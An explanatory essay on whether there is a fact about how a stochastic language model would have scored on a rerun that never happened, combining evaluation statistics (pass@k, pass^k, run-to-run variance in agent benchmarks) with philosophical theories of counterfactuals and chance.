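# Whether there are facts about what a stochastic AI model would do in reruns that never happen

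## What does it mean to say that a model would pass if it were run again?

A large language model is a computer program that writes text one small piece at a time. In ordinary use it picks each piece partly at random, so it may pass a test once and fail the same test the next time. People who build, buy or regulate these systems still talk as if a model that passed once would pass again. Often nobody checks, because a rerun costs money or the model has gone out of service. Is the claim that the model would pass again then true, false or neither? Philosophers have long argued over the same puzzle about coins that nobody tosses. Theories of what a probability is and theories of what makes an "if … would" sentence true both bear on it.

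### How a run comes out

The pieces of text, called tokens, are words, parts of words, symbols, and special markers such as the one that ends a text. At each step, the model's neural network takes in all the text so far, including the prompt, and gives every token in its vocabulary a score. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of them all. In *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) give an example with a vocabulary of only four words. After "So long and thanks for", scores of 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that" become probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08.

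The program then has to choose a token. It could always take the most likely one, which here is "all". Programs usually draw a token at random instead, which Jurafsky and Martin compare to rolling a die. Here the draw gives "all" a little under half the time and "that" about one time in twelve. The program adds the drawn token to the text, feeds the longer text back into the network, and repeats until it draws the end marker.

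Temperature controls how much the draw matters. The program divides every score by the temperature before applying softmax, so a temperature of 1 leaves the scores unchanged. At 0.1 the probability of "all" rises to 0.95, and at 10 the four words have nearly equal probabilities, between 0.23 and 0.27. By convention, a temperature of 0 means always taking the most likely token.

The probability of a whole text follows by multiplication:

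P(w₁ … wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁ … wₙ₋₁)

In the textbook's example, the word after "all" is "the" with probability 0.77, so the continuation "all the" has probability 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34. Suppose a test passes any answer that begins "all the" and fails the rest. The model's pass chance, meaning its probability of passing on a single run, is then about 0.34. For a serious test, the pass chance is the sum of the probabilities of all the texts that count as a pass, which nobody can calculate in practice because there are far too many of them. Changing the temperature, the prompt or the marking rule changes the pass chance.

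Current tests mostly involve agents, which are models that use tools over many steps. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* calls one attempt at a task a "trial" and the logic that scores it a "grader". If the task is to book a flight, the grader checks the database for a reservation, regardless of what the agent wrote. Here, a run is one complete attempt, and a rerun is another attempt at the same test under the same stated conditions.

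Each tool result goes back into the text that the network reads, so one different token early on can lead to a very different run. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) collected 60,000 runs of coding agents on a benchmark of 500 software problems, with ten runs per problem for each configuration. Pairs of runs often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens and went on to different solution strategies. An agent's score on the whole benchmark varied by between 2.2 and 6.0 percentage points across its ten runs. Even at temperature 0, one agent's score ranged from 19.8% to 25.2%, because rounding in the arithmetic and the way servers batch requests can change which of two nearly tied tokens is chosen.

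Scores can vary much more on single tasks. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of office work in real business software, includes an expense-reimbursement task on which one Qwen model scored 0.80 on its first run and 0.10 on its third. A Doubao model scored 0.10 all three times, so some failures repeat. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) write that "one run is a draw" after running each of six agent-model pairings 52 times on one machine-learning task.

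### Four things "it would pass again" can mean

Suppose a model has a 0.9 chance of passing a test. It takes the test once and passes, and nobody ever runs it on that test again.

The 0.9 is stipulated here, and a single pass would be poor evidence for it. It also applies to only one test. A benchmark score averages over many tests with different pass chances, and can be far from the chance for any of them. One agent in the study by Bjarnason and colleagues had an average single-run success rate of 34.4%. If it had had that same chance on every problem, it would have solved about half a percent of them five times out of five. It solved 15.5% of them that consistently, because some problems were easy for it and others almost impossible.

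Now somebody says of the model in the example, "It would pass if it ran again." That could mean any of these:

- The next rerun would pass.
- At least so many of *n* reruns would pass, for instance nine of ten.
- In a long or endless series of reruns, the share of passes would be 0.9.
- Each rerun would have a 0.9 chance of passing.

Speakers switch without noticing between saying that a model would pass its next rerun and saying that it has a high chance of passing, but neither claim implies the other. If each rerun would have a 0.9 chance of passing, it does not follow that the next one would pass, because it would also have a 0.1 chance of failing. A model that would pass its next rerun may still be unreliable, since even a model with a 0.2 chance of passing sometimes passes.

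The claims about counts need one more assumption, that the reruns are independent. This means that the result of one makes no difference to the probabilities for the others. It is a fair assumption when nothing carries over from run to run, as Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka arranged by giving every run its own fresh container. Probabilities of independent events multiply, so the probability that all ten of ten reruns pass is

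0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.349.

If a model "would pass again" in the sense of having a 0.9 chance of passing each independent rerun, it has a 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.349 chance of passing all ten of ten reruns, so it would more likely than not fail at least once. The probability of exactly nine passes is 10 × 0.9⁹ × 0.1 ≈ 0.387, since the single failure can fall in any of ten places. The probability of at least nine passes is the sum of these two, about 0.736.

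AI developers use the standard terms pass@k for the probability that at least one of *k* runs passes and pass^k for the probability that all *k* pass. Anthropic's engineers describe an agent with a 75% success rate per run, which has about a 42% chance (0.75³) of passing all three of three runs. For the model in the example, pass@3 is 0.999 and pass^3 is 0.729. Since both figures follow from the same chance of passing each run, a developer could publish whichever one better suited its purposes.

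If a model has a 0.9 chance of passing each time, the probability of exactly ninety passes in a hundred reruns is only about 0.13, while the probability of between 85 and 95 is about 0.94. With a thousand reruns, the probability of a share of exactly 0.9 falls to about 0.04, but a share close to 0.9 becomes nearly certain. So "the share would be 0.9" is very likely to be true of a long finite series only if it means "about 0.9". Anyone who means exactly 0.9 has to talk about the value that the share approaches in an endless series.

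The multiplication gives a probability of 0.349 that ten reruns would all pass, but it does not show which result would have occurred.

The arithmetic also works the same way whatever a probability is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) covers all the main theories of what it is. On frequency accounts, a probability is the share of successes, either in the trials actually made (finite frequentism) or in the endless series there would be if the trials went on for ever (hypothetical frequentism). On propensity accounts, it is the tendency of a physical set-up to produce an outcome; Charles Sanders Peirce wrote in 1910 that a die has a certain "would-be". On best-system accounts, which David Lewis pioneered, chances are the probabilities in the laws of the theory that best combines simplicity, strength and fit with everything that actually happens.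 On degree-of-belief accounts, a probability is the confidence of some suitably rational person.

The choice between them changes what the four claims mean. For a hypothetical frequentist, "each rerun would have a 0.9 chance" and "the endless series would have a share of 0.9" mean the same thing. For someone who thinks probabilities are degrees of belief, the 0.9 describes how confident a person is, and a better-informed person might have a different number.

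### The nearest worlds

All four claims have the form "if A were the case, C would be the case". Philosophers call such sentences counterfactuals, which is slightly misleading because A need not be false. In the example, A is false because there is no rerun.

A counterfactual leaves most of its conditions unstated. A standard example, from Nelson Goodman in 1947, is a match that nobody strikes. "If I had struck it, it would have lit" seems true, but only if there was oxygen in the room, the match was dry and the wind was low. "If the model ran again" similarly assumes the same weights, prompt, temperature, tools and marking. The tester can't control all of these conditions. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka fixed the agent versions and model names in their experiment, but point out that the builds, load and routing behind a hosted model can change at any time.

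Stalnaker (1968), in *A Theory of Conditionals*, addressed which unstated facts to hold fixed when supposing that A is true. He started from Frank Ramsey's test for belief, in which you add A to what you believe, make the adjustments needed to stay consistent, and see whether you then believe C. He turned this into a condition for truth using possible worlds, which are complete ways that things could have been. The relevant world is the one where A is true but which otherwise differs as little as possible from ours. The counterfactual is true if C is true in that world, and false if C is false there. David Lewis developed a similar theory that allows ties for the nearest world. Put simply, a counterfactual is true on his version when C holds in *all* the nearest worlds where A holds.

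"Nearest" cannot mean most alike overall. Kit Fine showed this in 1975 with an example that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019) retells. If Nixon had pressed the nuclear button, there would have been a nuclear war. But a world where he presses it and a short circuit stops the missiles is much more like ours than a world in ruins is. Lewis responded in 1979 by ranking what makes a world nearer. Avoiding large violations of the laws of nature matters most, followed by matching actual events exactly over as much of space and time as possible, and then avoiding small violations. Approximate likeness counts for little or nothing. A world where the model passes again is therefore little or no nearer to ours just because that pass resembles the one in its real run.

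The nearest-worlds condition gives a clear answer for many claims about testing. If the marking script is an ordinary deterministic program, it would have given the same transcript the same mark a second time, because it does so in every nearby world where it runs again. The condition is harder to apply to a rerun of the model itself. The nearby worlds where the model runs again share the weights, the prompt and the temperature, but the sampler makes fresh draws, so the run passes in some of those worlds and fails in others.

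### No answer, or an answer nobody can have

A claim is determinate if the facts make it true or false, whether or not anyone can find out which. Suppose a tester ran the model in March, and a disk failure then destroyed the transcript and the score. "It passed in March" is still determinate, because the run took place and the model either passed or didn't. The claim about a rerun that nobody made may also have an answer that no one can find out, or it may have no answer at all.

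Not knowing what a model would have written is easily confused with there being no fact about what it would have written. In *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024) begin with a story that a model wrote about a Captain Lyra, and ask how it would have continued if the model had named her Captain Maeve instead. They write that "we cannot know", which is a claim about knowledge. A few pages later they make the stronger claim that the ordinary process of generation does not determine what the model would have written. If nothing else determines it either, there is no fact for us to be ignorant of.

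Philosophers have defended both positions about chancy counterfactuals in general. Stalnaker asked in 1968 where to look for the facts, "or counterfacts", that make counterfactuals true. H. Orri Stefánsson argued in 2018 that there are basic facts about how matters would have turned out, which can make a counterfactual true even when we cannot know it. Alexander Kocurek argued in 2022 that most ordinary counterfactuals are unsettled, much as some people think claims about an open future are unsettled until the time in question. Others call such counterfactuals false, which treats them as determinate. No experiment could decide between Stefánsson and Kocurek, since on either view a tester who never reruns the model has nothing further to find.

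They do differ over what the 0.9 can be a probability *of*. If people are asked how likely it is that a fair coin, never flipped, would have landed heads if flipped, the natural answer is 50%. Similarly, one would say that the model in the example would probably have passed, with probability 0.9. Taken at face value, that is the probability that a counterfactual is true, which makes most sense if the counterfactual has a truth value to be uncertain about. This is some evidence for hidden facts, though only from the way people talk. Someone who rejects hidden facts can reply that the 50% is just the chance that heads would have had, and the 0.9 is the chance that a pass would have had.

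## Is there a fact about how one more run would have come out?

If a model's draws are truly a matter of chance, it is hard to see what could determine how an extra run would have gone. Jeffrey (1977) made this point in *Mises Redux* about a coin that nobody tosses, writing that "there is no telling whether the coin would have landed head up". He meant that there is no fact to find out, not just that nobody can find it out. He compared the question to asking what mass a tenth planet would have, at a time when astronomers counted nine.

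Hájek, in *Most Counterfactuals are False*, thinks a fact about the coin is harder to defend than a fact about the planet. Astronomers might work out a sensible answer about the planet from how matter is spread around the solar system, and nothing in the idea of mass rules that out. But a fact about how the coin would land would determine the outcome, Hájek argues, and then the toss would not be chancy. The same argument applies to a language model whose sampler draws on a truly chancy source, such as quantum noise, though not to most samplers, which use pseudorandom numbers that a seed fixes in advance. Anyone who says there is a fact that the rerun would pass seems to deny that it had a 0.1 chance of failing.

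This doesn't quite follow. Suppose a coin lands heads on Friday. On Thursday it had a 0.5 chance of landing heads, and many people would accept that it was also true on Thursday that the coin would land heads the next day. That was true because of how Friday's toss went, and its being true didn't cause the coin to land heads. So there can be a fact about the outcome of a chancy toss, as long as the fact isn't one of the causes of the outcome. But for the coin that nobody tosses, there is no toss to make such a fact true.

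Robert Stalnaker illustrated this in 1984 with two stories, which Hájek quotes in full. In the first, Tweedledee and Tweedledum toss a fair coin, but someone runs off with it before they can see how it landed. Tweedledee is convinced that it landed heads and Tweedledum that it landed tails. Neither has any reason for his belief, but one of them is right. In the second, the thief takes the coin *before* the toss, and they argue about how it would have landed. Stalnaker wrote that in this case there is "little inclination to say that one of them must be right". He would say that neither counterfactual is true unless someone can point to a fact that makes one of them true.

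The stories carry over to model testing. If two engineers argue about a run whose score a disk failure destroyed, a backup could still turn up and show which of them is right. But no backup could settle an argument about a rerun that never happened because the provider shut the model down first. Hájek stresses this difference in the coin case, where a thief could reveal how the hidden toss landed but not how a toss that never happened would have landed. He also goes further than Stalnaker by saying that Tweedledee and Tweedledum are both wrong about the toss that never happened. He holds that counterfactuals about chancy outcomes are false, not merely indeterminate like the claim that a bluish-green car is blue.

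### Conditional excluded middle

Stalnaker's verdict on the stories is surprising, because he was also the best-known defender of a principle on which one of the two brothers seems to be right. Conditional excluded middle can be written as

(A > C) ∨ (A > ¬C)

where "A > C" stands for "if A were the case, C would be the case", "∨" for "or" and "¬" for "not". Assume that every run either passes or fails, with crashes and timeouts counting as failures. Then, according to the principle, either the model would have passed if it had run again, or it would have failed if it had run again.

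Conditional excluded middle is easily confused with two weaker claims. Everyone agrees that if the model had run again, it would have passed or failed. Everyone who accepts ordinary logic also agrees that either it would have passed or it is not the case that it would have passed. David Lewis, who rejected conditional excluded middle, considered what would have been true if the composers Bizet, who was French, and Verdi, who was Italian, had been compatriots. As Hannikainen (2011) explains in *Might-counterfactuals and the principle of conditional excluded middle*, Lewis denied that Bizet would have been Italian and also denied that he would not have been. Lewis saw no conflict between these denials and the obvious truth that Bizet would have been either Italian or not Italian.

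The disagreement comes from how many worlds can be nearest. Stalnaker assumes a single nearest world, in which the rerun either passes or fails, so one of the two counterfactuals is true. Lewis allows several worlds to tie for nearest. If the rerun passes in some of them and fails in others, both counterfactuals are false.

Lewis admitted that denying both sounds like a contradiction, and much of the case for the principle rests on how such denials sound. If somebody says "If I were to jump on the ice, I would fall in", the natural way to disagree is to say "No, you wouldn't fall in". Hardly anyone would say "It is not the case that if you were to jump, you would fall in", which leaves open what would happen.

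Williams (2008), in *Defending Conditional Excluded Middle*, gives a stronger version of this evidence, building on work by the linguists Kai von Fintel and Sabine Iatridou. He compares "No student would have passed if they had goofed off" with "Every student would have failed to pass if they had goofed off". These seem to mean the same thing. So do these two sentences about ten models that each took a test once:

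- No model would have passed if it had run again.
- Every model would have failed if it had run again.

"No model is so-and-so" means that each model is not so-and-so. So the sentence beginning "No model" means that, for each model, it is not the case that it would have passed. The sentence beginning "Every model" means that each model would have failed. If these are equivalent for every group of models, they are equivalent for a group of one. For a single model, then, "it is not the case that it would have passed" is equivalent to "it would have failed". Either the model would have passed or it is not the case that it would have passed, so either it would have passed or it would have failed.

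Rejecting the principle leads to odd claims about such groups. Suppose that each of the ten models has a 0.5 chance of passing, and that "it would have passed" and "it would have failed" are both false of each one, as Lewis's theory implies. Then no model would have passed and no model would have failed, which together sound absurd. Williams says that denying conditional excluded middle comes to seem "rather heroic".

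Another argument, set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Debates over Counterfactual Principles*, appeals to probability. If nobody flips a coin, people naturally give 50% to "it would have landed heads" and 50% to "it would have landed tails". Both can't be true, so the probability that one or the other is true is the sum of the two, 100%. For a model with a 0.9 chance of passing, the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, which also add up to 1. Someone can resist the argument by taking these figures to be only the chances of the outcomes, but it still makes conditional excluded middle look like part of how people reason about such cases. Mandelkern (2018), in *Talking About Worlds*, likewise finds support for the principle in how confident people are in conditionals, as opposed to which ones they are willing to assert.

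Jeremy Goodman (2016), in *Consequences of conditional excluded middle*, adds the argument he finds most convincing. If someone asked how a coin would have landed had it been flipped, the most natural reply would be "I don't know", which is hard to make sense of if there is nothing to know.

### A hundred identical coins

Todd, Rabern and Schwarz, in *Illusions of Commutativity*, think the principle commits us to too much. They imagine a hundred fair coins, exactly alike and truly chancy, that nobody ever flips. If conditional excluded middle holds for each coin, there is a fact about how each would have landed if all hundred had been flipped. Exactly one of the roughly 1.3 × 10³⁰ possible lists of results is then correct, perhaps one beginning "tails, heads, heads, tails". What about the coins, or the rest of the world, could make it true that one coin would have landed heads and its neighbour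 tails?

The same puzzle arises for a hundred copies of a model on identical machines, each with a 0.9 chance of passing, if nobody runs any of them. It is far more likely that some would have passed and some would have failed than that all would have passed, since the chance of a hundred passes is only 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 38,000. But every copy has the same weights, prompt, temperature and hardware, so nothing about any copy could have made it one of the failures.

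If there is still a correct list, it must rest on facts about how chance trials would have come out that nothing else explains. Todd and colleagues call these primitive counterfacts, adapting Stalnaker's word for whatever makes counterfactuals true. They give several reasons to avoid them. Primitive counterfacts conflict with the view, often called Humean, that all truths about what could or would happen rest on truths about what does happen. They would make physics radically incomplete, since physics gives only the chances for an unflipped coin. And it is hard to see how anyone could discover them, even in principle.

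All of this assumes that nothing in ordinary physics settles the result. On a common reading of quantum mechanics, the present state of the world and the laws don't settle whether a photon will reflect off a pane of glass, and if the photon never reaches the glass, no later event settles it either. Todd and colleagues point out that on a rival theory, Bohmian mechanics, a hidden variable does settle such outcomes. If something similar were true of the source of a model's random draws, there might be an ordinary physical fact about how the rerun would have gone, and nobody would need to posit a primitive one. The hundred coins are therefore a problem only for someone who wants both real chances and definite answers.

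Goodman accepts conditional excluded middle and argues that a lot follows from it. He borrows a universe that Max Black described in 1952, which contains only two duplicate iron spheres orbiting each other. The principle implies that there is a fact about which sphere would have been heavier if one had been heavier than the other. So exactly one of the spheres has the property of being the one that would have been heavier, and they are not perfect duplicates after all. Goodman takes this to support the old doctrine that no two things share all their properties. The result also conflicts with physicalism, roughly the view that the physical facts fix all the other facts.

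The argument about the spheres also applies to two copies of a model, neither of which is ever run. Conditional excluded middle implies that there is a fact about which copy would have passed if exactly one had. The copies therefore differ in a way that no inspection of the weights or the machines could reveal. Goodman thinks this is startling but true, and that rejecting the principle just to save physicalism "smacks of wishful thinking".

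### "Should", "want" and "usually"

Todd and colleagues reply to the evidence from language that many other words show the same pattern, although nobody accepts an excluded middle for them. "No one who is here should leave" seems to mean "Everyone who is here should stay". By Williams's reasoning, it would follow that anything a person might do is something they either should or should not do, but many things are optional. "No student wants to leave" seems to mean that every student wants to stay, but a student may not care. A two-year-old who has never heard of Homer neither thinks that Homer was real nor thinks he wasn't.

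Their most useful example for thinking about models is "usually". If a model has a 0.5 chance of passing, it neither usually passes nor usually fails. Nobody infers that it must do one or the other just because "None of these models usually passes" sounds much like "All of these models usually fail".

In all these cases a speaker can cancel the impression by mentioning the possibility in between. For example, a speaker can coherently say that you can eat whatever you like, so it's not the case that you should eat pizza and not the case that you shouldn't. Stress can also weaken the impression. "None of the coins would have landed *heads*" suggests that they would all have landed tails. "None of the coins *would* have landed heads" suggests this less, because the stress draws attention to whether anything settled how they would land. Todd and colleagues hear the same difference with "should".

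They also offer a possible explanation. People who ask what Bob thinks of Sam's intelligence assume that he has an opinion. So if the answer is "Bob doesn't think that Sam is smart", they conclude that his opinion is unfavourable. Similarly, people who ask whether a model would have passed or failed assume that one of these is so. If the answer is "It's not the case that it would have passed", they conclude that it would have failed. On this explanation, they are relying on an assumption that the meaning of "would" does not guarantee.

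Goodman objects to explanations of this kind. Nobody would say "I don't know" when asked whether the present king of France is bald, because they would be accepting that France has a king. If the question about the coin also rested on a mistaken assumption, "I don't know" ought to sound just as wrong, and it doesn't. Todd and colleagues can answer that the assumption behind a word like "think" differs from the one about the king in other ways too. They also point out that people who hear a short story about a coin may well suppose that some unmentioned detail settles how it would land, which would give them good reason to say "I don't know".

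This seems to be the weak point in the evidence. Williams and Goodman show how people talk when they aren't thinking about whether anything settles the outcome. An engineer who knows the sampler is truly random, and has just thought about the hundred copies, can comfortably say "Nothing settles it". Todd and colleagues make it much harder to argue from the grammar of "no student would have passed" to facts about runs that nobody made, though they don't claim to have refuted the principle. They allow, for instance, that stress on "would" might change its meaning to "determinately would", which would explain the effect of stress while keeping the principle.

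### Living with primitive counterfacts

A few philosophers accept primitive counterfacts because they are useful. John Hawthorne hinted at the idea in 2005, and Stefánsson's *Counterfactual Skepticism and Multidimensional Semantics* (2017) develops it in detail. The paper begins with the sentence "If you had dropped the plate, it would have fallen to the floor", which seems plainly true. But on a common reading of quantum mechanics, there was a tiny chance that the plate would have flown off sideways. If that chance is enough to keep the counterfactual from being true, then nearly every counterfactual that people rely on is not true either.

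Primitive counterfacts remove the problem. A basic fact makes it true that the plate would not have flown off sideways, even though there was a chance that it would. Stefánsson also discusses a coin with a 0.9 chance of landing heads, which is like the model with a 0.9 chance of passing. Without primitive counterfacts, the 0.1 chance of failing seems to prevent "it would have passed" from being true, but with them the sentence can be true despite that chance. The two engineers who argued about a rerun after the provider shut the model down would then be much like two people arguing about a destroyed score. One of them would be right, although they could never learn which.

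To get this result, Stefánsson openly gives up the Humean view. He also accepts that no fact we could discover, even in principle, would settle whether Bizet and Verdi would both have been French. He thinks this is acceptable because every solution is counterintuitive in some way, and because he wants to avoid concluding that most of what people say about what would have happened is untrue.

He does think that people can have evidence about these facts, and in a sense they could. A tester with a thousand copies of a model could run five hundred, chosen at random, and use the share that passed to estimate how many of the others would have passed. But someone who believes only in chances would make the same estimate from the same runs. The estimate is just as good whether or not the hidden facts exist, so it gives no reason to believe in them.

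Primitive counterfacts add a definite answer for each copy, but no tester could ever use that answer. If a model has a 0.9 chance of passing, knowing that chance already gives a tester everything that could guide a decision. The plate example may still be a reason to accept primitive counterfacts.

### True on every choice of world

Stalnaker wanted to keep conditional excluded middle without saying that either Tweedledee or Tweedledum was right. In 1980 he did this by treating "nearest world" as vague, using a method called supervaluation that Bas van Fraassen had developed.

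If a patch of colour is on the border between red and orange, one could draw the line to count it as either, and nothing in the meanings of the words makes one line better than the other. "It is red" is true on some ways of drawing the line and false on others, while "It is red or orange" is true on all of them. If truth means truth on *every* admissible way of drawing the line, "It is red or orange" is true, although neither "It is red" nor "It is orange" is true.

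For a rerun, which world counts as the nearest varies between admissible choices. Each choice picks exactly one world where the model runs again. The model passes in some of these worlds and fails in others, and nothing about the actual world favours one choice over another.

| | If the chosen world is one where the rerun passes | If the chosen world is one where the rerun fails | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
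| "It would have passed" | true | false | indeterminate |
| "It would have failed" | false | true | indeterminate |
| "It would have passed or it would have failed" | true | true | true |

This explains why Williams's sentences, "No model would have passed" and "Every model would have failed", sound equivalent. They are true on exactly the same choices. It also fits the hundred coins. Every choice supplies a complete list of results, so it is true that the coins would have landed in some order. But different choices supply different lists, so it is not true of any specific order that the coins would have landed in it.

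The figure of 0.9 is harder to reconcile with Stalnaker's view. If truth means truth on every choice, then it is certain that "it would have passed" is not true of a chancy run, so the probability that it is true is 0. A supporter of Stalnaker could say that the 0.9 measures something else, such as how much weight to give the choices on which the model passes. Then 0.9 and 0.1 still add up to 1. But the supporter can no longer use the argument from probability in its original form, because it took the 0.9 to be the probability that a sentence is true.

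Todd and colleagues call Stalnaker's approach the best way to defend the principle, but argue that classical logic brings the counterfacts back in. For a rerun, their argument goes like this:

1. Either the model would have passed or it would have failed.
2. If it would have passed, then "it would have passed" is true, and if it would have failed, then "it would have failed" is true.
3. So one of those two sentences is true.
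4. Nothing except a primitive counterfact could make either of them true.
5. So there are primitive counterfacts.

Stalnaker can reject step 2. If we choose a world where the rerun passes, then on that choice the model would have passed. But "it would have passed" is still not true on *every* choice, so by his standard it isn't true. Step 1 then holds but step 3 doesn't. Todd and colleagues reply that the argument doesn't need the word "true". If the model would have passed, there is a primitive counterfact that it would have passed, and likewise if it would have failed. Together with step 1, this gives the conclusion.

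He would have to reject this version too, and he has some grounds for doing so. If the border patch counts as red, that is because of its colour and where somebody has drawn the line. Nobody would look for an extra fact of redness. In the same way, if, on some choice of world, the model would have passed, that is because of the chances and because the choice fell on a world where it passes. No primitive counterfact is needed. The logic shows that there are such counterfacts only if one also assumes that the world must supply whatever settles a counterfactual, which Stalnaker denies. The objection still has some force because the argument *looks* valid to people who follow it, and the main evidence for conditional excluded middle is also about which inferences look valid.

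Goodman's harder objection concerns duplicates. Choices of nearest world treat duplicates differently, whereas any line between red and orange puts two patches of exactly the same shade on the same side. Every choice picks out one of the two identical copies as the one that would have passed if exactly one had. So by Stalnaker's own standard it is true, not merely indeterminate, that the copies differ in this respect, though it is indeterminate which has which property. Goodman compares this with the claim that only one of two physically identical collections of particles makes up a chair, though it is indeterminate which. Anyone who thinks that the physical facts settle which things are chairs would have to reject that claim.

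One way to resist the comparison is to treat "would" like "left". Suppose two identical spheres float in empty space. From almost any viewpoint, exactly one of them is on the left, but no one concludes from this that one sphere has a hidden property of being on the left. If speakers supply a choice of world when they say "would", as they supply a viewpoint when they say "left", then the difference between the copies is just as harmless.

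Stalnaker may not have been content with that. In 1984 he wrote that counterfactuals allow "finer discriminations between possible worlds" than anyone could make without them, which suggests that he thought they describe something about the world. But the comparison with "left" shows that someone can keep conditional excluded middle as a rule for using the word "would" without believing in any facts about how unperformed runs would have gone. For example, if the two engineers had bet on the rerun before the provider shut the model down, they could agree that one of them would have won and still be right to call off the bet.

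## If chance is involved, is "it would pass" false, even for a model that almost always passes?

A model with a 0.99 chance of passing a test fails about once in a hundred runs. Anyone who had watched it pass all afternoon would probably say that it would pass if it ran again. Hájek thinks that this is false, and that it would still be false of a model that failed only once in a million runs. His argument, applied to a rerun that nobody makes, has four steps:

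1. If the model ran again, there would be some chance of its failing.
2. So if it ran again, it could fail.
3. "It would pass if it ran again" and "it could fail if it ran again" can't both be true.
4. So it is false that it would pass if it ran again.

The first step only assumes that the sampler is truly chancy, and the size of the chance makes no difference to the rest.

Most of the evidence for step 3 comes from how people talk. It sounds contradictory to say "It could fail if it ran again, and it would pass if it ran again." If one engineer says the model would pass, another can disagree just by pointing out that it could fail. It is also odd to say "It could fail, and furthermore it's not true that it would pass", because the second half seems to add nothing. A record of past failures supports "it could fail" about as much as it counts against "it would pass".

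Keith DeRose suggested in 1999 that "it would pass" and "it might fail" can both be true, but that it is wrong to say both. On his account, "it might fail if it ran again" means roughly "for all I know, it would fail if it ran again". Someone who adds "it would pass" then claims to know what they have just admitted they don't know. Hájek answers that this leads to a stranger scepticism than his own, because anyone who knew that the sampler was random could never properly say that the model would pass, even if it were true. He would rather call such sentences false and let people go on saying them.

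He also has an argument that doesn't depend on chance. Suppose a thin glass has one small tough spot on its base. He says that "If the glass were struck, it would break" is false, because it might be struck on the tough spot. Similarly, "if the model ran again" usually leaves open which random numbers the sampler would use. If some of those numbers lead to a failure, the same argument applies to a sampler that uses pseudorandom numbers, even though each list of numbers has a fixed result.

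### A useful rounding error

If Hájek is right, people say false things about reruns all the time, but this rarely does any harm. He explains that the false sentence is close to a true one. "If I were to jump, I would come down" is false, but "If I were to jump, I would come down with chance 0.99999993" may well be true. The speaker has rounded a very high chance up to certainty, as has someone who says that the model would pass when it would have a 0.99 chance of passing.

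Even the sentence that states a chance can be false, because the true figure is unlikely to be exactly 0.99 and a description such as "the same test" may fit set-ups with slightly different chances. So Hájek prefers vaguer versions, such as "with chance at least 0.97" or "with very high chance", and testers have good reason to prefer them too.

Rounding a high probability up to 1 is harmless only when the remaining chance doesn't matter. Hájek's example is "If I were to buy a lottery ticket, it would lose", which people take back when somebody reminds them that the ticket might win. Rounding 0.99 up to 1 might do no harm before a single demonstration, but if a company is about to have the same agent process ten thousand invoices, the rounding leaves out about a hundred failures.

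### Each rerun would pass, and at least one would fail

A natural reply is that Hájek's standard for "would" is too strict. Perhaps "it would pass" is true if the chance of passing would be high enough, say above 0.95. The model with a 0.99 chance meets this standard.

The trouble starts when we combine claims about several reruns. If the first rerun would pass and the second would pass, then surely both would pass. In the notation used earlier for counterfactuals, with "∧" for "and", the rule is:

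From A > B and A > C, infer A > (B ∧ C).

Hájek calls this rule Agglomeration. Both Stalnaker's and Lewis's theories include it, and it is hard to see how it could fail. If B and C would each be true if A were, then they would both be true if A were.

Now suppose that the model were to run 299 more times, with the runs independent of each other. The first rerun would have a 0.99 chance of passing, which is above 0.95, so by the proposed standard it would pass. The same goes for the second rerun and for every other one up to the 299th. By Agglomeration, all 299 would pass. But the chance that at least one of them would fail is

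1 − 0.99²⁹⁹ ≈ 0.9505,

which is also above 0.95. So by the same standard, at least one would fail. Applying Agglomeration once more, we get the result that if the model ran 299 more times, every run would pass and at least one would fail.

With 298 reruns the chance of at least one failure would fall just short of 0.95. In general, for a threshold *t* and a pass chance *p* above it, the contradiction appears at the smallest *n* for which

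1 − pⁿ > t.

Taking logarithms, this is the smallest whole number greater than ln(1 − t) / ln p. Raising the threshold only means that the example needs a more reliable model and more reruns:

| Threshold *t* | Pass chance *p* | Smallest *n* |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.99 | 299 |
| 0.99 | 0.999 | 4,603 |
| 0.99999 | 0.999999 | about 11.5 million |

Hájek's own example is a coin with a 0.999999 chance of heads, tossed a hundred million times. The chance that it would land heads every time is about 3.7 × 10⁻⁴⁴. He gets the same result without relying on independent trials by using a large lottery. If a high enough chance of losing made it true that a ticket would lose, then each ticket would lose, yet some ticket would win.

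We can't avoid the contradiction by saying that most of the 299 reruns would pass but a few would not, because the reruns are all alike and nothing could justify picking out, say, the 41st as one that would fail. We could avoid it by requiring a chance of exactly 1 for "it would pass" to be true, but then that claim is no longer true of the model with a 0.99 chance. The only other option is to give up Agglomeration.

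### Leitgeb: high chance as truth

Leitgeb (2012), in *A Probabilistic Semantics for Counterfactuals. Part A*, develops a full theory on which "if A were the case, B would be the case" is true if and only if the conditional chance of B given A is very high. He argues that "If the match were struck, it would light" means almost the same as "If the match were struck, it would be very likely to light". He also wants the truth of counterfactuals to depend on chance, which science already uses, rather than on an intuitive ranking of possible worlds.

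The usual formula for conditional probability,

P(B | A) = P(A ∧ B) / P(A),

has no value when P(A) is 0. This matters for reruns, because once a provider has deleted a model, there may be no chance left that it will ever run again. Leitgeb therefore treats conditional chance as basic, so that the chance of passing given a rerun can be 0.99 even if the chance of a rerun is 0.

*Probabilities of counterfactuals and counterfactual probabilities* (Hájek 2014) describes Leitgeb's response to examples like the 299 reruns. Besides truth, Leitgeb's theory has a standard of *approximate* truth with an exact threshold, and Agglomeration fails for approximate truth. With a threshold of 0.95, "it would pass" is approximately true of each rerun. It is also approximately true that five reruns would all pass, since 0.99⁵ ≈ 0.951, but not that six would, since 0.99⁶ ≈ 0.941. This is a reasonable way for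 errors to add up, and they add up similarly when scientists draw conclusions from several slightly inaccurate premises.

Hájek objects that a high chance is not a kind of approximate truth. It is approximately true that light travels at 3 × 10⁸ metres per second because the real speed is close to that figure. But if a run had a 0.99 chance of passing and failed, that chance is no reason to think it came close to passing, since it may have booked the wrong flight on the wrong day.

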